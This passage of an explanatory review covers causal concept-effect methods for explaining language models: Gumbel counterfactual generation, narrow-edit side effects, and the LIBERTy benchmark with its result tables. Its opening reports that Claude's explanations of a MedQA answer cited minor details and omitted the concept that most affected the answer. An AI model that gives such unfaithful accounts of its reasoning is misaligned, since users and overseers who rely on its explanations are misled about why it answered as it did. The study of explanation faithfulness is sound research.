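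Claude's score of 0.45 on this question means little, because none of the concepts affected its answer. On a MedQA question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused to eat, its explanations never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

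Like the single-rewrite estimate, this method counts GPT-4o's unrequested edits as part of the concept's effect. The divergence is never negative, so these errors cannot cancel between questions. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. The estimated effect of each would then be near zero, and an explanation that cites them would look unfaithful even if the model relied on them.

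### Fixing the sampling noise

Matton and colleagues needed 50 responses to each question because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to two versions of a question can differ by chance alone. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this random variation by using the same random numbers before and after changing the model. They ask what a particular text would have been if the modified model had written it.

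This requires a structural causal model of text generation, which they build with the Gumbel-max trick. The language model gives each token a score, which can be the logarithm of its probability. The trick adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability.

For example, suppose that a model continues "The Louvre is in" with Paris, Rome or London, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An edit to the model swaps the probabilities of Paris and Rome. One draw of the noise gives:

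| Token | Noise | Score before | Total before | Score after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.1 | −0.51 | **−0.41** | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| Rome | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.51 | **−0.01** |
| London | 1.2 | −2.30 | −1.10 | −2.30 | −1.10 |

The original model writes "Paris", and the edited one would have written "Rome". If the noise had been 1.5, 0.2 and 0.3, both models would have written "Paris", with totals of 0.99 before the edit and 0.30 after it.

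The noise that produced an existing text is unknown, but each chosen token must have had the highest total of score and noise. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore sample noise that meets this condition. For each token in the text, they draw the highest total first, then draw the other totals from Gumbel distributions truncated to stay below it, and subtract the scores to get the noise. With this noise, the original model would reproduce the whole text. They then run the modified model with the same noise.

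*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same trick and emphasises a property called counterfactual stability. If a model chose token A over token B when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and a change shifts them to 0.7 and 0.3, the counterfactual token must still be A.

### Side effects of narrow edits

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether interventions meant to be narrow leave unrelated text unchanged. They tested five interventions on GPT2-XL and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Two used MEMIT, a later method by the developers of ROME, to edit the model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome and the koala's habitat in New Zealand. Two others steered the model's internal states, one towards honesty and the other from male to female biographies. The last was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

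The original models continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences. These texts were unrelated to the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly narrow edit should have left them almost unchanged. The MEMIT edits came closest, with an edit distance of 10% to 15% of the text's length, and the other interventions changed the texts more. Since an unmodified model would have reproduced each text exactly, the intervention caused all of these differences. For example, after instruction tuning, a text about an Egyptian weightlifter described a squash player instead.

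The edit distance doesn't show how much of the difference is a direct effect. Changing one token changes the context for all later ones, so a small early change can produce a very different sentence.

The researchers also collected 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. Other details also changed, including the museum's founder in one sentence, who went from "Bernard le Gendre" in 1308 to "Pope Hadrian" in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of the edit or a result of the model's associations with Rome. If it results from those associations, the new founder is part of the total effect of moving the museum.

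The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edited model would name Paris in a new text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this way of fixing the noise always makes the observed token more likely. In the three-token example, the edited model writes "Paris" 30% of the time, but in the cases where the original model wrote "Paris", the counterfactual is "Paris" 50% of the time.

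The counterfactuals also depend on the choice of Gumbel noise. A program could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 and write "Paris" if it is below 0.6, "Rome" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "London" otherwise. After the edit, the first boundary moves to 0.3. With this method "Paris" can never turn into "London", but with Gumbel noise it does so about 4% of the time. The two methods produce each city with the same probability as each other, both before and after the edit, so no amount of generated text can show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by its simplicity and its long use in research on human decisions.

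Recovered noise can also help write counterfactual texts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to generate alternative versions of student writing, and adjusts the noise to control how closely the new text resembles the original.

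## 2026: LIBERTy and structural counterfactuals

Ravfogel and colleagues had to infer the random numbers behind an existing text, but researchers who generate the texts themselves can record those numbers. Toker and colleagues did this to build LIBERTy (LLM-based Interventional Benchmark for Explainability with Reference Targets), which they released in January 2026 and published in the Findings of the ACL conference in July.

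LIBERTy creates counterfactuals without human editors. These counterfactuals are structural, meaning that one variable of a fully specified causal model changes while all the random inputs stay the same.

### From equations to a text

For each dataset, the researchers wrote a set of equations in which every concept is a small whole number. An equation adds up the concept's causes and a normally distributed random input, then rounds the result and cuts it off at the lowest and highest permitted values. These are the equations for job applications:

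$$\begin{aligned} E &= \text{round}(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E) & V &= \text{round}(0.2\,E + 0.3\,S + \varepsilon_V) \\ S &= \text{round}(0.45\,E + 0.25\,A + \varepsilon_S) & C &= \text{round}(0.15\,(E + W) + \varepsilon_C) \\ W &= \text{round}(0.5\,A + 0.3\,E + \varepsilon_W) & Q &= \text{round}(0.3\,(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q) \end{aligned}$$

Gender *G*, race *R* and age group *A* are drawn at random. They influence education *E*, which influences socioeconomic status *S*, work experience *W*, volunteering *V* and certificates *C*. The applicant's quality *Q* is the label a screening model should predict.

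GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values, without access to the equations. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero so that it always picks the most probable word, and two versions of a statement therefore cannot differ by chance alone.

But then each combination of concept values would produce only one text, and the texts would all have similar stories. To add variety, the researchers also give GPT-4o a persona and a template. The persona has a few facts about the writer, such as a motive for choosing the career, and the template outlines how a real statement was organised. Both are random inputs, so they stay the same in the counterfactual.

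### One CV through Pearl's three steps

One of the published examples is the statement of a 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high school education, nine years of experience and a low socioeconomic status. Suppose we want to know what a screening model would have done if she had been a man. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. **Abduction** finds the random inputs behind the original text. Here they are on record, along with the persona and the template.
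2. **Action** sets gender to "male" and leaves the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction** computes everything that depends on gender again, using the old random inputs. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values.

The published example doesn't list the random inputs, so the ones in this table are invented to fit it:

| Concept | Random input | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.00 | 0.40 → high school | 0.80 → bachelor's |
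| Socioeconomic status | 0.20 | 0.45 → low | 0.90 → medium |
| Work experience | 0.10 | 0.60 → 6–10 years | 0.90 → 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.30 | −0.30 → no | 0.20 → no |
| Certificates | 0.25 | 0.40 → no | 0.55 → yes |
| Quality | 0.10 | 0.40 → not recommended | 1.00 → potential hire |

The new statement describes a man with a bachelor's degree, medium socioeconomic status and a certificate. The reference effect is the difference between the screening model's outputs on the two statements, so it is a total effect. An editor following CEBaB's rules would have changed the gender and kept the high school education.

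The equations are only loosely based on labour statistics. They code race as a number (0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian applicants), so changing an applicant's race from Black to Asian adds 1.2 levels of education before rounding. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the benchmark measures how a model reacts to texts and isn't meant to describe real applicants.

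### What else changes in the text

The published counterfactual for the marketing applicant raises her socioeconomic status from low to medium. In the equations, this change can affect only volunteering, and it would almost never do so for her, because the random input would have to be 2.75 standard deviations above its mean. Socioeconomic status is the only concept on the list that changes, but GPT-4o also added to her statement that she has led teams and increased client engagement, and removed the claim that her testing strategies improved her campaigns.

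A screening model might well react to a claim of leadership, and that reaction would be part of the reference effect of socioeconomic status. This is correct by the benchmark's definition, which treats GPT-4o as the equation that turns concepts into text. But the reference effect then includes patterns in GPT-4o's writing that no explanation method could predict from the concepts alone.

The same thing happens in a published interview with a male nurse. When the nurse's gender is changed to female, the equations move her from psychiatry to intensive care, as intended. But the new version also loses the nurse's name, James, and the statement about first training for a higher licence.

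### The three datasets

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | interview with a nurse | medical forum post | personal statement |
| Label | no, verbal or physical violence | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | three levels of quality |
| Concepts | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |
| Concept values found by annotators | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
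| Plausibility of the pair (out of 5) | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |

The violence equations follow a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the concepts include the nurse's department and seniority. In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, each of which is absent, mild or strong. Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for training and testing the explained models and 500 for the explanation methods. None of these have counterfactuals, but each text in the separate test set has up to three, each for a randomly chosen change.

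Thirteen annotators checked 349 single texts and 312 pairs. They rated the writing as fluent (4.85 out of 5) and coherent (4.79). The main weakness was in the CVs, where they could not find about one in seven concept values. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a value is missing from the text, changing it may not change the text, and the reference effect will be too small.

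The plausibility question was whether the same person could have written both texts in a parallel world. This doesn't test whether anything irrelevant changed, and the marketing applicant's two statements would probably score well on it.

### The order-faithfulness score

Toker and colleagues score each method on two measures. The first is the ICaCE error, the distance between the estimated and reference effects, as in CEBaB. The second quantifies the order-faithfulness condition of Gat and colleagues as the share of pairs of concept changes that the method ranks in the same order as the reference effects.

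Suppose that three changes to one CV have these effects on the probability of "recommended":

| Change | Reference effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Different race | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Volunteering added | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The method correctly ranks education above race and volunteering, but wrongly ranks volunteering above race. Two of the three pairs are right, so the score is 0.67. Doubling every estimate would change the error but not this score.

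A method that ranks the changes at random gets half of the pairs right on average, so 0.5 is the score to beat if there are no ties. A method that estimates zero for every change ties every pair, so its score depends entirely on how the benchmark counts ties. The condition doesn't settle how to count them. It requires the first estimate to be larger if and only if the first effect is larger. When the estimates are tied but the effects are unequal, this is false if the larger effect comes first and true if it comes second.

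The results suggest that ties often count as errors. Using LLM-generated texts to explain the language model Llama-3.1 on the disease data gives a score of 0.10. Without ties, the estimates would have put nine pairs out of ten in the wrong order, and reversing them would give 0.90, far more than the best method's 0.66 for that model. More likely, many edits left Llama's answer unchanged, so several estimates were zero. A score below 0.5 can therefore mean that a method found no effects, rather than that it ranked them backwards.

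### Results for single texts

The researchers explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on the benchmark's labels, and only prompted GPT-4o and the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

For the generated counterfactuals, another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, edited each text. It had instructions to keep the confounders fixed and let the mediators vary. The matching methods averaged over the three most similar texts with the new concept value, and they differ in how they define similarity:

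- **Fine-tuned matching** compares the encodings of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label.
- **ConVecs** compares the predicted probabilities of all concept values.
- **Label matching** requires the other predicted concept values to be the same. It is the sampling baseline from CEBaB.
- **Sentence-encoder matching** and **pre-trained matching** use encoders with no training on the task.

Each cell in the next table gives the error, where lower is better, and then the order-faithfulness score, where higher is better.

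| Method | Average | Violence | CVs | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34, 0.74 | 0.32, 0.76 | 0.35, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.75 |
| ConVecs | 0.44, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.73 | 0.47, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.70 |
| Label matching | 0.45, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.66 | 0.48, 0.69 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | 0.49, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.69 |
| Pre-trained matching | 0.51, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.64 | 0.50, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.65 |
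| LLM-generated counterfactuals | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.58 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.67, 0.36 |
| LEACE | – | – | – | 0.65, 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching performs best on every dataset, but it has an advantage with one of the five explained models. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and so is that explained model. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Without DeBERTa, its average error rises to 0.39, which is still lower than for ConVecs (0.46) and generation (0.56). For Llama, it is no better than the two untrained encoders.

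The researchers tested LEACE only on the disease data, where erasing a concept has a clear meaning because a symptom can be absent. LEACE also needs access to a model's internal states, so they applied it only to the three fine-tuned models. On those models and data, LEACE did slightly worse than generation (error 0.59, score 0.47) and much worse than fine-tuned matching (error 0.29, score 0.79).

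The LEACE result calls for caution because, according to the appendix, the researchers fitted the projection on the hidden states of a model's final layer but applied it at the embedding layer. If that is accurate, LEACE's guarantee does not apply, since a projection that hides a symptom in one layer may not hide it in another.

### Global rankings

A user may also want to know which concepts matter most to a model overall. To build the reference ranking, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute causal concept effects over the classes and average the sums over all changes of a concept. The score is again the share of correctly ordered pairs, out of 21 pairs for seven concepts and 28 for eight.

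| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Label matching | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Pre-trained matching | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| LLM-generated counterfactuals | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

These are averages of the published scores for each model, and a few differ from the printed averages by 0.01 or 0.02. The score of a random ranking of seven concepts has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so small differences between methods mean little. ConceptSHAP, which also did badly on CEBaB, scores below chance on all three datasets.

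Generation does better here than on single texts, evidently because averaging over many texts removes some of its errors. On the violence data, it performs as well as label matching, and for GPT-4o it orders 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, as many as fine-tuned matching. On the disease data, it remains at chance.

### The reversal

On CEBaB, generation had beaten every matching method. The next table compares the methods tested on both benchmarks. The CEBaB figures come from Gat and colleagues and are averages over five explained models and three distances, where each estimate uses one substitute text. The texts, models and classes differ between the benchmarks, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

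| Method | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-generated counterfactuals, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Label matching | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Pre-trained matching | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Generation and fine-tuned matching trade places, with generation falling from first to last. Toker and colleagues discuss only generation's fall and describe their matching results as similar to the earlier ones. But on CEBaB, matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the star ratings did no better than picking a random review with the new value, and both had an error of 0.66.

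The success of fine-tuned matching is hard to explain. On CEBaB, a fine-tuned encoder probably picked reviews with the same rating as the original, which hid the effect. On the violence data, changing gender has a large effect on DeBERTa's output, yet the method's error for that model is only 0.11. The researchers credit "task-specific representations", but the CEBaB encoder had those too.

#### Imitating human editors

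Toker and colleagues attribute the failure of generation to CEBaB, which they think rewards methods that imitate human editing. LIBERTy's references come from the causal equations, which Gemini has never had access to.

This is a good explanation of why generation did so well on CEBaB, but it is less clear that it explains why generation did badly on LIBERTy. Most of the poor result there comes from the disease data, the only dataset on which generation is far behind. On the violence and CV data together, its average error is 0.50, about the same as for the two untrained encoders. For GPT-4o on the CVs, its error of 0.43 is the lowest of any method, while the matching methods range from 0.50 to 0.58.

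#### Consequences that change too

CEBaB's editors changed one aspect and held the others fixed, while LIBERTy lets a change to one concept affect the others that depend on it. Perhaps Gemini can change an applicant's gender in a text but cannot predict how a different gender would have affected the applicant's education.

The disease data are evidence against this. Five of the seven symptoms have no consequences in the equations, and the other two, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect only headache. For most changes, the total effect is therefore the same as the direct effect and Gemini has nothing to guess, yet generation does worst on these data.

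Label matching is further evidence against it. The method searches for a text in which all other concepts have their old values, so it estimates the direct effect. That is the wrong quantity for the violence and CV data, yet label matching still beats generation on both.

LIBERTy also tests four prompts on the CVs with the three fine-tuned models. It reports that the prompt about confounders and mediators worked best, and uses that prompt everywhere else. But in its table that prompt has an error of 0.57 and a score of 0.54, while a prompt called "Fix All" has 0.54 and 0.58. The printed version of "Fix All" lists every concept and, despite its name, allows Gemini to adjust them. The differences are small, and fine-tuned matching had an error of 0.28 on the same data and models.

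#### Texts from the same source

Matching draws its candidates from texts that GPT-4o wrote with the same instructions and pools of personas and templates as the references. Texts edited by Gemini are partly in Gemini's style rather than GPT-4o's, so a classifier that reacts to style will treat an edited text differently from the reference, even if the edited text has the right concepts.

CEBaB's candidates also came from the same collection as the test reviews, so a shared source doesn't guarantee good matches. But LIBERTy makes matching easier in another way, because its labels depend only on the concepts and random noise. The persona and the template don't help predict whether a nurse will experience violence, so a fine-tuned model gains little by using them. Any text with the right concept values is then a good substitute, regardless of who the writer is or what their hobbies are. In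 a real personal statement, many details outside a list of eight concepts could affect an applicant's chances.

If this is right, matching should lose some of its lead with models that were never given the labels, and it does. ConVecs has a lower error than generation by 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.15 for Qwen, but only by 0.06 for GPT-4o. Llama is an exception, with a difference of about 0.11, most of which comes from the disease data.

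#### Why the disease data are different

None of these readings explains the disease results. One possible explanation is that the prompt told Gemini to keep the disease fixed, since the disease is a common cause of the symptoms in the causal graph and so counts as a confounder. Asked to remove a migraine patient's sensitivity to light but keep the migraine, Gemini might compensate elsewhere in the post, as an editor might if asked to improve the service in a review but keep it at three stars. The appendix gives prompts only for the CVs, so it doesn't show whether Gemini received this instruction.

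Averaging over three matches may also have helped matching a little, but it cannot be the main cause, because on CEBaB even ten matches did worse than one generated text.

### How strongly the models react

The counterfactual pairs also show how sensitive each model is to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's output over the classes and average the sums over all pairs. They compare the result with the true effect on the label, which they obtain by simulating the equations. These are the figures for the violence data:

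| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Seniority | 0.831 | 0.645 | 0.713 | 0.208 | 0.413 | 0.560 |
| Department | 0.595 | 0.569 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |
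| Licence | 0.595 | 0.452 | 0.656 | 0.211 | 0.279 | 0.572 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.525 | 0.307 | 0.597 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.613 |

If each simulated nurse has one definite outcome, a change of outcome counts as 2, so the true effect of 1.271 means that changing a nurse's gender changes the outcome in about 64% of cases.

Llama reacts about equally to every concept change, so an explanation method has hardly any order of effects to recover. This probably explains why most matching methods score near 0.5 on order-faithfulness for Llama on these data.

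#### The claim about demographic concepts

According to the abstract, "proprietary LLMs show markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts", probably because their developers trained them to avoid bias. The version published in July still includes this sentence. For GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, sensitivity is well below the true effect for gender (0.594 against 1.271) and age (0.300 against 1.154), but above it for race (0.724 against 0.484). Its sensitivity to race is the highest of the five models. In the reference ranking for GPT-4o on the CVs, race is the third most important concept, after work experience and education.

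GPT-4o's reactions to other concepts are often weak too. Across the violence and CV data, its average reaction is 54% of the true effect for race, gender and age, and 65% for the remaining concepts. The difference is modest, and the true effects are not a natural standard for a model that never saw the labels. Llama's reactions are weak for every concept in the violence data, so they don't indicate special caution about demographics.

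These are also total effects. In the violence equations, race and gender both influence the nurse's department, to which GPT-4o reacts very strongly (1.203). A change of race shifts the department by 0.67 steps on average before rounding, and a change of gender shifts it by 0.5. GPT-4o could therefore react more to a change of race than to a change of gender even if race had no direct effect on its output. Testing for a direct effect would require counterfactuals with the department held fixed. LIBERTy's equations could supply them, but the published table doesn't separate direct and indirect effects. Testing the explanation about bias training would also require a version of the model without that training.

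#### The fine-tuned models

Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflects the causal structure best among the fine-tuned models. On the violence data, it differs from the true effect by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. On the CVs, however, DeBERTa is closer (0.18, compared with 0.22 for Qwen), and Qwen predicts the correct label for only 49% of the statements.

They also take the remaining gaps as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't capture the causal structure. But some gap would remain even for a perfect model that outputs probabilities. Suppose a change moves half of a group of nurses from no violence to verbal violence and the other half from verbal to physical violence. Every outcome changes, so the true effect is 2. A model that can't tell the two halves apart should move its probabilities from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), an effect of only 1.

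### A follow-up on the disease data

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), a group that partly overlaps with the LIBERTy team, use LIBERTy's disease posts in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* to draw a causal graph of how a language model gets from a text to its answer. Their graphs run from the text to the concepts that the model perceives and then to the prediction, whereas LIBERTy's run from concepts to text to prediction.

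The model being explained classifies the texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and marks which classes each concept supports in each text. Because the original texts cover few combinations of concepts, the model also writes chains of counterfactuals. For example, it might have to rewrite a post about a headache that gets worse in the light to weaken the link between light sensitivity and migraine. The researchers keep the new text only if the model then marks the concept as intended and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. After a failure, the model gets feedback and can try again up to five times. An algorithm then derives the graph from the accepted texts.

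All three models tested, Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, recovered the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations but connected them differently. On real movie reviews, the models identified different concepts. LIBERTy's posts mention every symptom plainly, which makes the symptoms easier to identify.

No true graph exists for comparison, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues checked whether a node's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. When the node was the diagnosis, its direct causes predicted the model's answer with 63% to 67% accuracy, while the other sets averaged 56% to 61%. This is indirect evidence for the graph, because good predictors need not be causes.

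The study does not repeat the comparison of explanation methods, but it relies on counterfactuals written by language models and uses the dataset where such counterfactuals gave the worst estimates in LIBERTy. The acceptance test may filter out the worst counterfactuals, but the researchers acknowledge that the same model writes and judges the texts. Scoring the accepted texts against LIBERTy's reference effects would show whether the test helps.
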